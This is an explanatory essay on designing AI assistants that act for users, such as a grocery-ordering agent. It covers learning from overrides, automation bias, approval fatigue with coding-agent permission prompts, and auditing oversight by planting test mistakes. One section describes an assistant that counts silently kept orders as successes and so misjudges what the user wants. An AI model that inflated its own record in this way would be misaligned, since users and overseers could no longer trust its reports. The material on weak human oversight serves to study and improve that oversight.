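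Other participants could not tell what they were teaching the thermostat. After one erased a batch of temporary changes from his schedule, the Nest seemed to stop learning altogether. He never found out why and thought it was probably his own fault. Another had often pressed a button to say he was still at home. When the energy-saving setting later stopped coming on, he suspected he had corrected it too often, but months afterwards he decided that the thermostat was badly placed to detect people.

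A man working at home in Arizona noticed that the temperature had risen to about 80°F (27°C) because the Nest had switched to its away setting. He turned that feature off, then walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours in case it still registered the house as empty. Turning the feature off was his only effective override, but it also stopped the Nest from cutting back the cooling when he was out. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in his absence, but he left the feature off because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

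Some people found ways round these problems. One owner constantly adjusted his thermostat for fun in its first week, so the schedule it learned was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Another set his schedule by hand so that the Nest would not learn from relatives who, in his view, chose wasteful temperatures. Both owners changed their behaviour to suit the software, as did some Electric Elves users who began arriving early for meetings.

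The participants were mostly men with technical jobs and a strong interest in gadgets, so other households would probably have had at least as much trouble. The study covers the first version of the product, and a later version could use more sensors. Yang and Newman doubt that more sensors would be enough, because some choices are unpredictable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

They propose *exception flagging*. The system learns from ordinary behaviour without asking for anything, but the user can mark an action that it should not learn from. They admit that she may not know at the time whether she is making an exception. It may be easier to tell afterwards, but then the designer has to find a good moment to ask. Whatever the method, she also needs to see and correct what the system has already learned. At launch, users of OpenAI's dots could not do this for individual memories.

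A natural time to ask a shopper about future grocery orders is when she cancels one. The assistant can offer "just this week", "stop ordering" and "ask me first", and cancel the order whether or not she picks one. It can also tell her what it will do next: "Cancelled. I will ask before ordering next Thursday." Yang and Newman recommend giving small explanations like this during something the user is already doing. Their participants rarely wanted to study how the thermostat learned, and most paid less attention to it once they had settled on a schedule.

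### Whether a little control makes people accept an imperfect forecast

An override can also affect whether people use the software at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) note in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people often reject a forecasting formula after learning that it makes mistakes, even though such formulas usually predict better than people do. They tested whether people would accept a formula more readily if they could change its forecasts.

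In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second group could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

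People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. In a third experiment, people who could make changes were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again. Those with tight limits on their changes were about as satisfied as those with no limits, and they made better forecasts after receiving feedback.

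Later research qualifies the claim that people dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to widespread reliance on software for recommending films, routes and investments. Both findings can be true, since in an earlier study by Dietvorst and his co-authors, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but turned against it after seeing it make errors. A shopper may likewise trust her assistant until the first unwanted delivery. The 2019 paper does not confirm or refute the effect of letting people adjust algorithms. The Nest interviews give that effect some informal support, since owners who disliked the learned schedule were often content as long as they could easily change it.

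The effect may not be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

The reason for limiting adjustments does not apply to the grocery order. A student's test rank is a fact, and people who adjusted the model's estimate of it often made the estimate less accurate. When the shopper removes the soup, she isn't predicting what she wants less accurately than the assistant did. If she could change only two items, she might feel in control, but she would still receive the other things she didn't want.

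### What one cancellation means

An assistant that learns from overrides has to interpret them. If the shopper cancels this week's order, she may be making an exception because a friend is taking her out to dinner. Her routine may have changed, perhaps because she now eats at work. Or she may want the groceries but object to the assistant ordering them before she had decided.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, can separate the first two explanations. Before the cancellation, suppose there is a 5% chance that her routine has changed. If it has not, she skips 8% of weeks, as in her record. If it has, she skips 90%. The probability that her routine has changed, given one cancellation, is

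$$\frac{0.05\times0.90}{0.05\times0.90+0.95\times0.08}=\frac{0.045}{0.121}\approx 37\%$$

Across the two possibilities, the chance that she will want the order next week is 0.37 × 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.92, or about 0.62. In the case with refunds, that is between the thresholds of 0.25 for asking and 0.81 for acting, so the assistant should ask.

| Evidence so far | Chance that her routine has changed | Chance that she wants next week's order | What the assistant does |
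|---|---|---|---|
| No cancellation | 5% | 88% | Orders |
| One cancellation | 37% | 62% | Asks |
| A second in a row | 87% | 21% | Stops |
| One cancellation, then a "yes" when it asks | 6% | 87% | Orders |

Asking the user after the first cancellation is useful because either answer nearly settles the matter. A second refusal also ends the arrangement under the sample permission's two-cancellation rule. That rule is stricter than the calculation because it applies even if the cancellations are ten weeks apart.

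How much the assistant can learn from a cancellation depends on the week. The 8% is an average over all weeks. If her routine hasn't changed, she skips 60% of orders in holiday weeks but only 2% in ordinary weeks. A cancellation in a holiday week therefore raises the 5% chance that her routine has changed only to 7%, and the assistant has almost no reason to doubt that she still wants her ordinary orders. A cancellation in an ordinary week raises that chance to 70%. The chance that she wants the next ordinary order then falls to 36%, so the assistant should still ask before it stops ordering.

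The designer also has to allow for her routine changing at any time. If the assistant's weekly updates leave out that possibility, ten orders in a row make a changed routine seem so unlikely that it would take 11 consecutive cancellations before a change became the more probable explanation. Adding back a small chance of change each week avoids this.

The assistant should respond differently when the user objects to being pre-empted, because the prediction was right. The shopper might reply "stop" at noon and then order the same basket herself at three. Software that records the cancellation as a failed prediction will wrongly infer that she no longer wants her usual groceries, when she disliked the assistant acting first. The assistant should keep its model of her routine unchanged and ask before ordering in future.

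Her next actions often show which explanation is right. If she orders a different basket and repeats it the following week, the routine model needs to change. If she edits out one item, the assistant has learned something about that item and very little about the rest. If her later actions don't make the reason clear, the assistant can ask why she cancelled, but she should never have to give a reason before the cancellation takes effect.

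### What silence means

Keeping an order doesn't show that the shopper wanted it. She may have missed the receipt, or decided that a few tins of soup were not worth a trip to the post office. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes a simulation in which this distinction affects what a household robot learns.

The simulation uses an updated version of the three HOMER households. The robot moves objects that it predicts the resident will need. When a move does not match her plans, the language model GPT-4o-mini chooses her response. She can leave the object where it is, put it back, or take it to where she will need it. The model is instructed to minimise her effort, and to have her put an object back only if leaving it would do harm or if she has no foreseeable use for it. In one example, the robot moves a mug to the coffee maker while she is resting. She has no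 plans for the mug, but she leaves it there because the spot is reasonable. If the robot counted this as a success, it would learn to do things that she merely tolerates.

Designers had usually tested such robots by comparing their predictions with a fixed record of what people did. That test cannot show what happens after the robot moves a bowl to the wrong shelf and the resident has to look for it. Patel and Chernova compared results on a fixed record with results from the responsive resident, using the F1 score, on which a perfect system scores 1. SLaTe-PRO, the system that predicts the next half hour of object movements, fell from 0.634 on the fixed record to 0.216 with the resident. STREAK, a later system designed to keep learning as households change, fell from 0.677 to 0.002. With the resident, STREAK created more work than it saved, a net increase equivalent to 160% of the moves the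 resident would have made alone.

Part of the damage came from errors that led to further errors. A misplaced object puts the household in a state the robot has not seen before, which makes its next prediction less reliable. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which each mistake permanently raises the error rate. If the rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point per mistake, the robot gets everything wrong after 90 mistakes. Real systems can recover when they retrain, so the model is a warning that errors can compound and not a forecast.

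Their own system, GAP, groups movements into activities such as making breakfast and predicts the activity first. It also estimates, for each object and destination, how often the resident builds on what the robot did instead of undoing it. After a rejection, it avoids repeating the same move that day. GAP reduced the resident's moves by a net 17.7%, compared with 2.1% for SLaTe-PRO. A robot with perfect knowledge of the resident's plans would have saved 44.4%.

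These results come from simulated people, and Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users need to check them. Designers also should not copy GAP directly, because it adjusts how early the robot acts, aiming for the resident to reverse or redo about a third of its moves. That rate may be acceptable when the robot is moving mugs, but a shopper who had to cancel every third order would switch the assistant off.

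### How a model can confirm itself

Counting the assistant's own purchases as successes can spoil a calibration check. It can also keep the assistant ordering after the user's routine has changed. Suppose that after the 50 recorded Thursdays, the shopper wants the usual basket only one week in ten. The assistant keeps ordering without asking, and she notices and cancels 30% of the orders she doesn't want.

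Over the next 50 weeks she wants about five orders. She cancels 13 or 14 of the others and keeps more than 30 she did not want. If the software counts every order she keeps as a success, it adds between 36 and 37 successes to the original 46. Her apparent rate over 100 weeks is then just over 82%, still above the 0.81 threshold, so an assistant relying on the model alone would continue to order. The limit of two cancellations in her permission would have stopped it long before then.

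The assistant can use the same update as before if it accounts for how often she misses an unwanted order. If her routine has changed, she keeps 73% of orders, made up of the 10% she wants and the 70% of the rest that she misses. If it has not, she keeps nearly 98%. An order she keeps without comment should therefore lower the chance that her routine has changed only from 5% to 3.8%. Treating her silence as approval would wrongly lower it to 0.6%. A cancellation still raises it to 37%, if she is equally likely to notice an unwanted order whether or not her routine has changed.

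Giving more weight to recent weeks also helps. The rate over the latest 50 weeks alone is 73%, which would at least make the assistant start asking. GAP weights recent behaviour more heavily, and each time it retrains, it chooses the weighting that best explains the newest observations.

The software should keep rejected acts in its training data and label them as rejected. Patel and Chernova tried training only on acts that the user accepted, in a version of the simulation where the resident follows a script. Discarding the rejected acts cut the net saving in the resident's moves by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of moves that the robot disrupted rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that the filtered data no longer resembled the household where the robot had to work, which still contained its mistakes.

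A grocery assistant should record who started each order and how the shopper responded. Orders she placed herself or approved after seeing the basket are good evidence of what she wants. An order she never opened is very weak evidence, and the assistant should not give it the same weight as one of the original 46. The designer can learn more when she returns to the receipt, adds items to the basket or asks for the same order again than when she does nothing.

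The most reliable remedy is to let her decide in some weeks. The assistant could ask her every fourth Thursday, even when its prediction is well above the threshold. In an ordinary week with a 98% prediction, asking leaves her about 0.13 worse off than ordering, or about 1.7 over the 13 questions in a year. Each unwanted order is 0.8 worse for her than no order, so the questions are worthwhile if they prevent at least three unwanted orders a year. If her routine changes, she will probably refuse at the next question, the assistant will ask again the following week, and a second refusal will end the orders. This would usually take no more than five weeks.

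## Checking that the user's control works in practice

Asking the shopper every fourth Thursday reveals a change in her routine only if she looks at the basket before she answers. If she taps "yes" out of habit, the assistant records another approval and keeps buying food she no longer wants, even though she has every form of override described so far. To find out whether her control works in practice, the designer has to measure how many of the assistant's mistakes she catches.

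### Why people leave an override unused

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some of them had a computer aid that usually pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the aid, although both groups had the same instruments.

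The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If approving the basket takes one tap and removing the soup takes six, the user is more likely to end up with soup they don't want.

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, as the user learns from each harmless one that reading the next will probably gain her nothing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured this with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. For its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the text of the prompt had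 changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The fall from 17% to 5% may therefore overstate the effect of fatigue, but even 17% is a poor result for a safeguard.

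In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described how operators gradually lose the ability to control an automated plant. Someone who runs a plant by hand practises every day and always knows roughly what state it is in. Once a computer does the routine work, she mostly watches, so her skills fade and she loses track of the plant's state. Her employer still expects her to take over when the computer fails, which is when the job demands the most skill.

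Measurements of lost skill are scarcer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using software that highlights possible growths. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

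*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The shopper used to look in her cupboards before she wrote a list. After a year of approving baskets, she may not know how much rice she has, and then she won't notice that a basket contains too much, even if she checks it carefully.

### When people do catch mistakes

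People can also resist a wrong recommendation, even in demanding work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that takes calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide which cases to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. The researchers could not ethically have misled workers on purpose, but the fault let them compare decisions made with correct and incorrect scores across 11,802 referrals.

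The workers did use the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have placed in its most serious category, and afterwards 71%. But they went against the score more often when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. In the most serious category, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool displayed in that category, but 57% of those it had put there by mistake.

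They coped much better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high, which made a clear difference only at the top of the scale. They could have done this without noticing that anything was wrong with the tool, because they had heard the call and could open the original records, which gave them facts that the faulty score left out. Their judgement seems to have been good. After investigating cases with scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

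Ben Green (2022) is much more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies give the public a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. A company that sells a shopping assistant could misuse the "yes" button in a similar way, by claiming that the shopper who tapped it was responsible for ordering twenty bottles of milk.

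An experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports his doubts about overseers. Pattie Maes, who argued for delegation in the 1997 debate, co-wrote the paper. The experiment gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to do with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the checks that participants had to run before handing it in. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of the 71 errors of this kind. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

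Every participant also had tasks in which the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore make people careful only briefly. However, the second result comes from just six people, and across all the tasks participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. One person interviewed before the experiment described how the care wears off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

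The settings differ in ways that help to explain the results.

| | Child-welfare call workers | Programmers with a coding agent | Testers of permission prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they could check against | The call itself and the original records | The task description, the code and their own tests | The text of the command |
| Practice without the system | They had made these decisions before the tool arrived | It varied, and self-rated experts caught 57% of hidden errors against 17% for beginners | Unknown |
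| What was at stake | A child's safety | A result in a study | A result in a study |
| How a mistake appeared | The score conflicted with other facts they had | The code looked finished and passed its checks | One bad command came among dozens of safe ones |
| Result | They investigated almost 60% of underestimated cases, against about 30% of similar-looking ones | They caught 39% of hidden errors | They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |

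*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar division. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, and five of those used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no such bias all had experts working on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many of the crowd workers had no incentive to check.

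The shopper resembles the call workers in most respects. She has information that the model lacks, she did her own shopping for years, and she pays for mistakes. She will probably notice if the assistant offers her a full basket in the week she flies to Spain. Twenty bottles of milk in the middle of a long list are more like the hidden errors in the programs, and she could easily miss them.

### How people supervise agents in everyday use

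Outside the laboratory, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve the prompts by reflex. Part of the difference may be that a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

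People change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

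Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that account, but they do not show that these users catch more mistakes, because nobody counted the mistakes they let through. Some interruptions are also not corrections. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. The agent also provides part of the supervision. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

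To study when people step in, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. They then used software to sort the people into four groups. *Hands-off* users almost never stepped in. *Hands-on* users stepped in often and took many steps themselves. *Collaborative* users made short corrections early on and handed control back. *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the job alone. The researchers chose the number of groups, so other data might divide differently.

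Some people stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or got stuck. Others had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, and realised this only when they saw the agent choosing one. A preview of the basket gives the shopper the same chance to notice what she forgot to specify.

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Users intervened at about one step in seven in the test data, so a program that always predicts "no" is right 85.3% of the time. The best of the trained models only matched that accuracy, but it did find some of the interventions, with an F1 score of 0.30 for them compared with zero for the simple program.

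Sixteen people later used an agent that asked for help when a model of this kind predicted that they would step in. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the ratings for an earlier agent that did not use such predictions. Twelve of the 16 had never tried the earlier agent, so this is a weak comparison. Predicting when the user will step in is also a risky way to decide when to ask. The researchers left hands-off users out of the training because there were no interventions to learn from. An assistant trained on one of these users would never consult her, although she may be missing the most mistakes.

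### Why accuracy hides a user who approves everything

The same problem arises when the designer assesses the user. Suppose an assistant that handles groceries, meetings and invoices makes 200 requests for approval, and 16 of them are mistaken. One user approves everything. Another reads the requests and stops 12 of the 16 mistaken ones, but also stops nine good ones.

| | Approves everything | Reads the requests |
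|---|---|---|
| Mistaken requests stopped, out of 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Good requests approved, out of 184 | 184 | 175 |
| Right answers, out of 200 | 184 | 187 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 93.5% |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 75% |
| Share of good requests wrongly stopped | 0% | 4.9% |

The two users have similar accuracy scores because good requests outnumber mistakes by more than eleven to one. If the careful reader had stopped 12 good requests instead of nine, both users would have scored 92%, even though she would still have caught three quarters of the mistakes.

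The share of errors caught is not enough by itself either, since a user who refused everything would score 100%. Subtracting the share of good requests she wrongly stops is a simple fix. The careful reader then scores about 70 points. Anyone who approves everything or refuses everything scores zero, and anyone who answers at random scores zero on average.

Sixteen mistakes is a small sample, but it is enough to tell these two users apart. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 48% to 93% for the user who caught 12 of the 16, and 0% to 21% for the user who caught none. By the reasoning of the off-switch game, deferring to the careful reader is worthwhile, but deferring to the other user gains nothing because she never refuses.

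In practice, the designer rarely knows that there were 16 mistakes. Only the 12 that the careful reader stopped appear as mistakes in the log. If nobody complains about the other four, they look like good requests that she approved. For the user who approves everything, the log may show no mistakes at all.

### Running the audit

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the quality of oversight as something designers can measure. For a personal assistant, the following figures would cover most of what matters.

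| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of known mistakes the user stopped, real and planted | Whether she catches errors |
| Share of good requests she stopped | Whether she is reading or refusing at random |
| Both shares, sorted by how many requests she had already answered that day | Approval fatigue |
| Share of her attempts to stop an act that took effect in time | Whether the override works |
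| Mistakes that surfaced later through returns, complaints or corrections | What she missed |
| Requests she never opened | Silence that the assistant may have counted as consent |
| Prompts she switched off and permissions she widened | Whether she is trying to escape the questions |

Asking the user how confident she is is less useful, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were almost as confident after missing an error as after catching one. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two cases either, and eye movements did so unreliably, so there is little reason to collect such intrusive data. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative when the researchers compared them with the same person's other ratings. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden error, against 5.8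 minutes when they missed it. Part of that difference was time spent repairing the code, so spending longer on a task does not prove that the user checked carefully.

The best way to learn which mistakes a user misses is to plant some. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. The shopper's assistant could occasionally show her a basket with twenty bottles of milk. Whatever she taps, the assistant buys nothing and then tells her, "That was a test. The basket contained twenty bottles of milk. Here is the real one."

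She has to agree to the tests in advance. She should know roughly how often they will come, but not when, and be able to end them at any time. A test must never reach anyone else, so the assistant cannot send a false invoice to see whether she recalls it. It also should not frighten her, for example with an invented message from her child's school. It should leave time for the real decision, as a test at noon does when the supermarket takes orders for another six hours. The results belong to her, and the company should not use a failed test to refuse a refund.

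The planted mistakes should resemble real ones and be of different kinds, such as a wrong week, a wrong quantity or a wrong address. If every test involves milk, she will learn to check only the milk. The tests should also be rare, because people look harder for something they find often, and frequent tests would make her seem more attentive than she normally is. The software must keep the tests out of the data that trains the routine model.

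If one request in every 20 is a test, 200 requests would include ten tests, enough to distinguish a user who catches 75% of mistakes from one who catches 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers. The first would catch fewer than five of the ten only about 2% of the time, and the second would catch five or more less than 1% of the time. The tests also help estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose a user catches three quarters of the planted mistakes and has stopped 12 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 16 real mistakes in all, so about four got through.

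At that rate, a weekly grocery order gives only two or three tests a year, too few to assess one person. The designer can combine results from many consenting users, but these describe the average user, so a shopper who never reads her baskets could still go unnoticed.

### When to replace requests with something else

The results show whether a request is worth making. Compared with acting unasked, asking pays if

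$$q\,c\,B - (1-q)\,w\,L > k$$

Here *q* is the share of requests that are mistaken, *c* is the share of those that the user catches, and *B* is the benefit of stopping one. *w* is the share of good requests that she stops, *L* is what she loses each time she does so, and *k* is the burden of being asked.

For the careful reader and the grocery order without refunds, stopping an unwanted order improves the result from −2 to 0.9, so *B* is 2.9. Wrongly stopping a wanted order reduces its value from 1.0 to 0.4, so *L* is 0.6. With mistakes in 8% of requests, the left side is 0.174 − 0.027, or about 0.147, slightly less than the 0.15 she loses by being asked. The earlier calculation favoured asking at a prediction of 92%, but it assumed that she always answers correctly. When she misses a quarter of the mistakes, asking and ordering give almost the same result.

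Asking this user is worthwhile if the question takes her only a glance and that effort is valued at 0.05. Asking a user who caught only 13.6% of mistakes would not be worthwhile, even if she never stopped a good order, because the benefit would be about 0.03. When users catch few mistakes, sending them more requests makes matters worse, and the designer needs a different safeguard.

A narrower permission, such as the £50 limit, works well when a simple rule can recognise the mistake. Making actions easier to reverse suits mistakes that people notice only afterwards, such as a missing item or a delivery on the wrong day. For those, a longer cancellation window helps more than asking the user another question beforehand.

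An automatic check can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, the check that replaced the prompts blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so their approval added very little. The check did well partly because a command's text often shows that it is dangerous. Nothing in an ordinary shopping basket shows that the shopper is going away, so no such check could replace asking her.

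Requests should therefore be few and concern things that only the user knows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person approving individual acts that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. This need not mean many requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, although Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests. The shopper might also give more attention to one question about her plans for the month than to four about separate baskets, as Claude Code users seem to do with plans.

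If users catch a high share of mistaken requests for approval, and mistakes are harmful, the designer should keep the requests. If that share stays low after a change to the screen or the timing, the assistant should no longer be allowed to take that kind of action on the user's "yes" alone. The designer should test again after each change, because users who answer fewer requests may read them more carefully or may forget how to judge them.

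### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

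Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic opposes such rules, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its testers' record with permission prompts supports it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could install a stop button and warn people about automation bias without finding out whether anyone uses the button in time. A warning may not be enough, since the programmers who missed 43 of 71 hidden errors had also received one.

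The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery.

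An assistant that reorders one household's groceries is normally not a high-risk system, so Article 14 does not require its maker to do any of this. However, the Act classes similar software as high-risk if an employer uses it to allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour.
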